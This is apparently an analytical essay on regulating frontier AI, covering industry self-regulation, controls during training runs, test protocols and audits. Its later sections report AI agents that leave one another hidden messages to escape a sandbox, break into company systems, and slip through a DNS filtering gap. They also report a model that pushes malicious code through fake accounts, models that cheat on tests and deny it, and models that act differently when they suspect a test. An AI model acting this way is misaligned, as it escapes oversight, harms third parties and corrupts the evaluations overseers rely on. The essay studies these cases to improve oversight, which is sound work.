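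Nguyen and colleagues propose that only money from outside the industry should pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, which has done classified research for decades, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Multi-year agreements would tie the companies' funding to model access, including access to internal systems, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

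Neutral funding is a more reliable safeguard than board seats, but someone has to provide it. Congress is the obvious source, though Thomas turned to industry because congressional funding is unstable. Writing specifications costs far less than testing models at scale, so one possible compromise is for Congress to fund the specifications and a levy to fund the testing.

Thomas also answers the charge of capture by arguing that each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will always gain from seeing it enforced against a rival. That may be true of a particular rule, but a dozen companies that meet constantly could also find that they all prefer lenient enforcement. His stronger safeguard is the supervisor's power to penalise the SRO for neglecting its duties and to act against developers directly.

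He also argues that finance has learned from its scandals. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC later required more diverse boards with seats for the public. But Thomas wants tests before release because an AI catastrophe might be irreversible. A regulator that improves only after each failure would be poorly suited to that risk.

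Graham Steele, a Treasury official responsible for financial institutions until January 2024, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) that self-regulatory organisations could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. In *Fear Itself*, also written for the Roosevelt Institute, Wilkins (2026) rejects self-regulation in favour of democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

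Thomas's plan addresses some of this criticism. The government supervisor could make and enforce its own rules, and new companies and their investors could object to anticompetitive rules during public comment. His point that compliance costs little compared with compute is less convincing for an efficient newcomer like the one in the earlier example, because a capability test might bring it under the rules despite its much smaller budget.

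His SRO would also deal only with catastrophic risks, leaving matters such as job losses and copyright to others. That is a sensible limit for a body of technical experts. Steele's concern would become serious if Congress created the SRO and then treated AI regulation as finished, or overrode state laws on subjects the SRO didn't cover.

### Private rules with the force of law

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts limit how far Congress can let a private body make law. An SRO's rules cannot take effect without government approval, and Thomas notes that some courts also seem to require that the supervising agency be able to edit them. In 2022 a federal appeals court held the law empowering a national horse-racing authority unconstitutional because the Federal Trade Commission could not rewrite the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks.

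The same doctrine also constrains enforcement. In 2024 another appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. An order to withdraw a leading AI model could harm its developer about as much as expulsion harms a brokerage. In April Thomas would have let the industry body suspend a model itself, but the ruling and the potential harm support his decision in July to leave suspensions mainly to the government supervisor.

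Free-market groups doubt that the model is constitutional. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that FINRA has the functional equivalent of administrative law judges although it is a private organisation. A law review article, *Between Contract and Command*, argues that such critics often confuse FINRA with a public agency and overlook that its governance is contractual. That defence would be weaker for an AI regulator whose members had to join.

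Making an SRO easier to defend in court tends to make it less independent. Congress expanded the SEC's authority over SROs in 1975 after experience exposed gaps in self-regulation, and federal officials have since taken over more and more of the decisions. In the words of Cato Institute (2026), the SEC went "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". Thomas would involve the supervisor this closely from the start, but would limit its edits to listed subjects and let developers challenge them in court. Even so, a president who controlled the supervisor could have it reject the SRO's rules or impose ones that the board had refused to write. An independent board would help by slowing such a president down and making the interference visible, but the SRO would still be far from independent.

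### Secrets and foreign trust

Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI regulator would soon produce such information, for instance by finding a reliable way to make a model assist with a dangerous virus. It would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, because it would have early access to every leading developer's unreleased models.

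Under the proposal, a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence community would help the regulator design better tests but would not write them. From the first day, the regulator would sort its findings into public ratings, results confidential to the developer, and classified details of what a model can do. These categories are meant to keep officials from classifying more and more.

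A private body would attract the same spies as a government supervisor, but it would start without the protections of an intelligence agency. It could reduce the danger by testing models on the developers' own computers, so that it never held copies.

Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protecting funding for work on matters such as privacy. This is compatible with Thomas's refusal to give foreign companies a vote, because the allied seats would go to governments. But allied representatives might still have to leave when the board discussed classified results.

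Kahn sees a more hopeful precedent in the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions many countries' drug regulators rely on heavily. A strict AI regulator might gain similar influence. But the drug agency is a public body with decades of experience and established methods for clinical trials. Nguyen and colleagues think the science of testing frontier models is too immature to justify that kind of confidence, and want the new body to call its early results provisional. Kahn also notes that a rule about access to the American market would not affect a model that another country built for its own military.

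### Whether a public agency could do the same

Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the main advantages of an SRO. It could fund the agency from industry fees, free it from civil service pay scales, speed up its rulemaking and put industry experts on its committees. He argues that Congress has never done this for a direct regulator and does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year.

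The salary argument for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is sound, but the rest of the case is overstated. Federal bank regulators already get most of their funding from the industry and set their own pay scales, though their pay is well below what AI companies offer. The case for an SRO therefore depends a good deal on whether a supervisor needs to employ the most expensive engineers itself. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator under White House control. A public supervisor could also hire outside evaluators for the most technical work and make the final decisions itself, which would give it much of the expertise without letting developers vote on the rules.

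## Controls before and during a training run

Most existing and proposed rules for frontier models apply when a developer releases a model. But a model can cause harm well before that. A thief can copy its parameters as soon as they are on the developer's servers, and employees may use it in their work before customers can. The developer can also lose control of the model during training or testing.

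OpenAI lost control of a model in this way in July 2026, while testing its models' hacking skills on computers it had tried to cut off from the internet. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left one another messages in an internal service for storing software packages, and used it to reach the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises OpenAI's account, in which the company called the incident a "warning shot". The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

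OpenAI now has three stages for its models: research, internal deployment and external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. The research stage has different risks because the model hasn't finished its safety training and may work in larger groups than it would after release. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work on a single mathematical problem.

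### Notice before the run

The EU already requires some warning, because a developer must notify the European Commission once it expects a run to exceed 10^25 FLOPs. That notice centres on the compute estimate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes a much fuller one. He starts from a voluntary promise that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate. Before a frontier run, a company would share:

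- the expected start and end dates and the expected compute;
- a description of the training data, including any biological sequences and the steps taken against tampering;
- the capability it expects, and whether the model will approach a risk threshold;
- its plan for monitoring the model during training;
- the location, owner, size and power source of the computing cluster, and its security measures;
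- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

The dates would let a testing agency reserve staff for the end of the run. The list of testers would help outsiders check afterwards whether the company did what it promised. A company that promised eight weeks of outside testing but allowed two would have to explain why.

A supervisor could also check the declared figures against one another. Suppose a developer declares 5 × 10^25 FLOPs for a 90-day run on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed those chips would perform about 3.9 × 10^26 operations, so the declared total implies a utilisation of 13%, well below the usual 20% to 60%. The supervisor could then ask the developer about the low utilisation, which may have an innocent explanation such as long interruptions.

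Belfield expects companies to object to the paperwork, but replies that they already have all this information and that compiling it would cost very little compared with the run. Commercial secrecy is a better objection, because rivals could use a run's dates and compute to learn about a company's costs and release plans. Details of the cluster's defences could also help an attacker. He would therefore make some items public and give the rest only to governments. For example, the public might learn that a company considers its security adequate, while officials would see the specific measures.

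The capability forecast is the least reliable item, and Belfield acknowledges that surprises happen during training. The forecast would still be useful as a baseline, because a half-trained model that already exceeds it deserves a closer look.

### Conditions for continuing

Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, and they or outside testers can test each one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes requiring reports at regular intervals, whenever compute passes set levels, and whenever a worrying capability appears. At formal checkpoints, training could continue only if the developers presented a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

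That plan is for a single centralised project, where Congress would authorise a board of experts to approve or reject the training of new models. With several rival companies, an outside supervisor would have to make those decisions. The safety case also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, because a run stops unless the developer can show that continuing is safe, whereas under ordinary testing it continues unless someone finds a danger.

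OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

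### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in 2026. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. Smaller training jobs continued. OpenAI's new safety monitoring added about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covered. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

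The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the job.

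OpenAI then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system with further simulated attacks, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). 日本時事新聞 reported that the pause lasted until 1 October and that OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking.

The company's safety case for that run relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it. As this example shows, a safety case can make it easy to identify which assumption failed, even when it does not prevent the failure.

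In November, OpenAI described a central halt system in *Control Room*. The system connects every research job in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the system fails, the models' output stops too.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job. If staff spent most of those two and a half hours in September deciding what to do, a faster switch would not have saved much time. OpenAI also decides for itself when to use the switch and when to resume. A supervisor with the power to pause a run would need the developer to have a system like this, and rules on who may order a stop and on what evidence. It would also need a way to confirm that the developer had obeyed.

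### Embedded evaluators

Developers can let outsiders observe training by placing them inside the company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He named METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, as a possible evaluator. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. Amodei says the White House's autumn accord with AI companies advocated similar steps.

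Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. If Anthropic's backers funded matching salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking. He likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse.

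Amodei's later proposal to make embedded evaluators compulsory addresses the concern about legal force, but not the one about pay. A levy on compute, like the one Thomas proposes for an industry regulator, could fund competitive salaries without letting a developer set them. Even well-paid evaluators would have little power of their own, because in Amodei's description they verify, report and assess, while someone else must decide whether to stop a run.

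### Inspectors and two thresholds

A stricter scheme would set two compute thresholds. Government or international inspectors would have to oversee any run above the lower threshold while it was under way, and runs above the higher threshold would be illegal by default.

Suppose the thresholds are 10^26 and 10^28 FLOPs, and a developer plans a run of 10^27. Inspectors would test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed share of the run's compute, such as 1%, or 10^25 FLOPs. They could pause training at any time if the model seemed to be getting too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer could appeal for permission to continue.

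Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, so that the end of a pause would not bring a sudden jump in capability. An international board could quickly vote to lower them if a discovery made training more efficient. The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let its regulator raise thresholds but not lower them. The scheme would also count compute much more broadly than the European Commission does. A model's total would include the compute of earlier models that supplied its parameters or training data, such as the teacher of a distilled model.

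The default ban has the advantage that nobody has to prove a particular model dangerous. But an exception would need a supermajority of the board and the consent of every participating country, so a single government could block any run above the higher threshold. Inspectors would also be hard to recruit. They would need experience with frontier AI but no past or present conflict of interest with the developer they inspect, and many people with that experience have worked for one of the few frontier companies.

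### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law that would combine several of these controls. It has five principles, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
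- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model for biological, cyber and other national security risks and for loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
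- **A speed limit.** The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a model with significantly greater capabilities, during which the developer could not use it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The developer could presumably use the time to study the new model.

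According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of liability. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called for mandatory testing in June. The November essay makes clear that the government's power to block dangerous AI would extend to training and internal use.

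The essay doesn't define "unacceptable risk". A confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would allow the government to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. That threshold specifies how much harm is enough but not how likely the harm must be, and likelihood is the harder of the two to judge in a half-trained model.

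None of the five principles is federal law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Anthropic has also taken several steps that no law requires. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as their developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

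The company will also try a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow longer.

The voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest legally required wait Amodei proposes. Anthropic can also end any of these steps whenever it likes. Amodei gives this as one reason for wanting a law, since a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

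### How much time the delays would buy

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate assumes that Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so it can start the later run with better methods. Lifland thinks the actual effect would be slightly larger than estimated.

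Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic could lose customers during a six-week delay while its research slows very little. The estimate also doesn't cover whether better security and alignment will make the model safer, which was the stated purpose of the delay.

The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. The AI Futures Project tracks two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

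| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. A law would have to define how much improvement counts, which is the same difficulty Ball and Ramakrishnan found in any rule about new models.

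Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results don't independently support Lifland's, since both depend on the same model of how AI would speed up its own development.

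In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The ratio falls from about 2.6 to 2.1 between their two cases, so the wait would probably need to be longer. Amodei's clause allowing an agency to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the initial 60 to 90 days.

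Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour will not save anyone. Whether the comparison holds depends on how close the danger is. If it is several years away, a short delay that lets researchers find a serious flaw could be valuable, but Amodei thinks fully autonomous self-improvement may be possible in the near future.

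### Competition with China

The usual objection to slowing down is that Chinese developers would catch up. Amodei shares this concern and gives it as one reason to reject a general pause. He would protect the American lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, guarding model weights and cracking down on distillation. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

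Lifland thinks it is far smaller than safety requires. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which will probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

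The objection hardly applies to advance notice or embedded evaluators, because neither has to slow a run. A wait that postponed superintelligence by four months would shorten a country's lead, but a country with good export controls would probably stay ahead. The objection is much more serious for the multi-year slowdown that Lifland wants, unless China also slows down.

### Self-interest and who sets the pace

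Anthropic's calls for regulation have drawn accusations of "regulatory capture", as Amodei acknowledged in September. The charge is that a leading company wants rules that would burden its rivals more than itself. This is plausible for audits and evaluators, which Anthropic has already started to pay for and which would cost a smaller developer more relative to its size. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which applies to models that advance the frontier and so falls mainly on whichever company is ahead. A company catching up might not have to wait at all.

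Karpf has a similar suspicion. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but argued in September that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, which was then leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay that sale. Karpf's main complaint was that the plan relied on the industry to regulate itself, and he favoured stronger enforcement by public bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

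Amodei answered much of this complaint in his November essay, where he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and proposed compulsory tests and a government power to stop training. Karpf could still reply that the head of a regulated company is outlining its regulation. The sensible response is to judge each rule by its likely effects, and to let Congress and outside experts set the details that matter most to Anthropic, such as how long the wait lasts and what counts as a new model.

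Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that their decisions are not arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports a government power to block training but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too weak. He would still rather officials decide than companies, which have a financial interest in the outcome.

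Congress may not settle the matter soon. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Democrats pass. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training.

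## Common tests and audits

Anyone who decides whether a model is safe enough to train further or release needs test results. A supervisor overseeing several developers also needs those results to be comparable across companies. Developers mostly run their own tests under their own conditions, so even when two of them test for the same danger and publish honest figures, an outsider may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

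### What a test protocol has to settle

An evaluation protocol is a written set of conditions for a test. Many tests of hacking skill use a "capture the flag" format, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Before anyone could compare two laboratories' results on such a test, the protocol would have to settle seven things:

- the task set, because a laboratory that picks harder tasks will make its model look less dangerous;
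- the tools and compute, including software, internet access and how long the model may work on each task;
- the number of attempts at each task;
- whether the developer's safeguards are on or off;
- the human baseline, meaning which people attempted the same tasks, with what help and in how much time;
- the scoring, including partial solutions and cheating;
- the uncertainty that the laboratory must state with its result.

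In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These settings are suited to measuring what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or got round its safeguards. With safeguards on, the same test would measure the product that customers use. Both results are useful, but a supervisor can't compare one company's result without safeguards to another's result with them.

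In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%, assuming the runs were independent. A rival model that did the same in six of 43 runs would not be clearly safer.

Scoring is hard because models cheat. When AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked, so scorers have to read the record of what the model did.

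A model might find the hidden data in a file that the testers left exposed by mistake. The protocol could require laboratories to report such cases separately, because a pass would overstate the model's skill at breaking into networks and a fail would ignore resourcefulness that would be useful to a real attacker.

### One model, four scores

Suppose a supervisor requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Suppose also that a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 30 easy tasks on a single attempt, a 10% chance of solving each of 40 medium ones, and no chance of solving the remaining 30. With one attempt at each task, it solves on average 30 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1 = 31 tasks, well below the 50 that would trigger extra safeguards.

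A second laboratory gives the same model ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of solving a medium task is now 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The model solves nearly all the easy tasks and about 26 medium ones, and fails with 56.

A third laboratory allows one attempt but supplies a debugger, a program for examining other software step by step. The debugger raises the model's chance of solving each medium task to 60%, so the model solves 27 + 24 = 51 tasks.

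| Conditions | Average tasks solved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no debugger | 31 | Pass |
| Ten attempts, no debugger | 56 | Fail |
| One attempt, debugger | 51 | Fail |
| Ten attempts, debugger | 70 | Fail |

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can often repeat an attack easily and see at once whether it worked, so ten attempts is realistic and possibly too few. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus might lose weeks to each failure, so the model's first answer matters more. Real attackers also have debuggers, so testing a model without one would put it under a handicap that they don't have.

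The score of 51 is also uncertain. If the 100 tasks are a sample of the many the supervisor could have chosen, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The protocol has to specify what happens to a model whose score falls inside that margin. For a severe risk, it would be sensible to apply the safeguards first and then test on more tasks.

A human baseline would not remove the difficulty. If human experts solve 45 of the tasks in a day and 65 in a week, a laboratory whose model solved 56 could describe it as either better or worse than an expert, depending on which time limit it chose for the comparison.

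### Procedural and substantive audits

An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, or whether the model is safe enough. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires it to run a set of biology questions before each release, and to alert its board if the model answers more than 60% correctly. In a procedural audit, the auditor looks for the dated results and, if the score was over 60%, the board's minutes. A substantive audit would examine whether the model meets a defined safety standard, regardless of the developer's own 60% threshold.

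Google would start with annual procedural audits by established audit firms, because there are no agreed substantive benchmarks or standards yet. Auditors can check whether a company ran a test without judging how much biological knowledge is too much for a model to have. Once FARO, the proposed industry regulator, had adopted and validated technical standards, developers might also have to submit their models to substantive audits.

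This is a reasonable order, but a company with a weak framework can still pass a procedural audit. In the example, the developer could set its limit at 95% and never have to alert anyone. Procedural audits would still give companies some practice at keeping records that an outsider can follow, which substantive auditors will also need.

Under Google's plan, auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models. Companies could respond to findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Standard documents protect trade secrets and make audits easier to compare. But developers write their own model cards, so an auditor who reads little else will mostly learn what the developer chose to include. Letting companies respond and plan corrections first is useful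 as long as the final report also records the auditor's original findings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter outside checks, in which auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information" would verify a company's claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole organisation, including its information security, safety decisions and the models it uses internally. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, each giving more confidence in the findings than the last, and recommends the first as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

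OpenAI's incident in July is a good argument for this wider scope, since an audit based on the documents for released models could easily have missed the research model behind it. Annual timing is another weakness, because a model released the day after an audit might not be audited for nearly a year, and by then a newer one may have replaced it.

### Quarterly updates and secret tests

Substantive audits need tests that stay informative, but public tests quickly become less so. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time the best-known measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was no longer a useful measure. Models had seen some of the problems in training, so they could score well from memory, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

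A test can also stop being useful even if its questions never leak. Once every frontier model scores 97% or 98%, the remaining differences may come mostly from badly written questions. A supervisor then can't use the test to tell a model slightly above a danger threshold from one far above it.

The standards body Hassabis proposes would update its evaluations regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace benchmarks that had become outdated or too easy. It would develop its first tests in consultation with the laboratories. Later it would build its own held-out tests, whose questions developers never see. These are meant to prevent overfitting, in which a developer tunes a model to particular questions and its score rises faster than its underlying ability.

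Frequent updates make it harder to compare models over time. If one model scores 40 on the spring test and its successor scores 45 on the summer test, the successor may be more capable or the summer questions may be easier. Educational test designers usually address this by reusing some questions from one edition in the next. The standards body could do the same, and could also run the older model on the new test, though that would add to the cost every quarter and require developers to keep old models available.

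A developer that runs the model on its own servers can read every question sent to it, so a held-out test may be fully secret only the first time it is used. Running the model on the tester's computers would avoid this but bring back the danger of theft of the model. As a compromise, the tester could keep a large stock of questions and use a different part of it for each developer.

Another drawback of held-out tests is that a developer whose model failed one could not check whether the test was wrong. Researchers found the faulty marking in SWE-bench Verified because they could examine the benchmark. Independent reviewers, working under confidentiality rules, could check the questions in held-out tests and hear appeals.

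### How far company policies agree

AI developers' safety policies are already similar in outline. METR compared the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger security and safeguards for models that reach those thresholds. They also tend to describe when the company will run its tests, when it would halt deployment or development, and who is accountable.

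Developers also agree on some of the thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has published a brief on biosafety thresholds. Broadly, developers distinguish a model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon from one that helps an expert make a new one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* draws roughly this line between its "High" and "Critical" levels.

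But the thresholds leave much to each company's judgement. OpenAI measures the help its model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. A rival could word its threshold identically but use today's search engines and chatbots as the baseline. It would then find less added help from an identical model, and might conclude that the model was below the threshold.

Formal standards could fill in some of the missing detail. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), by Ziosi and colleagues at the University of Oxford, compares company frameworks with general risk-management standards and treats the two as complementary. The frameworks are specific about dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they trigger, while the standards, used in many industries, give more guidance on how a whole organisation identifies risks, assigns responsibility and reviews its decisions.

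Google expects a FARO to draw on both the Forum's guidelines and formal standards. That would save time, although neither can yet provide a numerical threshold for how much help to a novice is too much. The policies seem to have converged on which questions to ask, but there is still no agreed way to measure the answers.

### Models that mention the test

Even a perfect protocol is less reliable when a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. In the worst run of AISI's July challenge, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted.

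AISI's researchers then replayed the scenario in simulation. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people were simulated. Yet it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

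Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but more often said they were being tested. Better training could explain the drop in attacks, or the models may have behaved well because they had noticed the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The distinction can considerably change how companies compare. Suppose one company's model attacks in 20 of 100 runs and mentions a test in 10, while a rival's model attacks in 5 of 100 and mentions a test in 60. On the raw figures, the rival's model looks four times safer. If neither model attacked in any run where it mentioned a test, their attack rates in the remaining runs would be 22% and 12.5%, making the rival's model less than twice as safe.

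Laboratories should therefore publish, alongside a model's score, how often it mentions being tested. This would not solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the runs in which it says nothing may differ in other ways. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. That seems right, since a model that attacks people on the basis of a poor argument that they aren't real could make the same mistake outside a test. Good behaviour by a model that has noticed the test is much weaker evidence.

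### METR's reviews

METR has shown that one outside group can assess several rival companies in the same exercise. Its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using a single assessor removes some of the differences in method that make companies' own reports hard to compare.

Its later reviews of Anthropic show how much an assessor's conclusions can depend on access. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument through a series of claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It lists as one limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

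METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

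This is much less reassuring than the shared conclusion suggests. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

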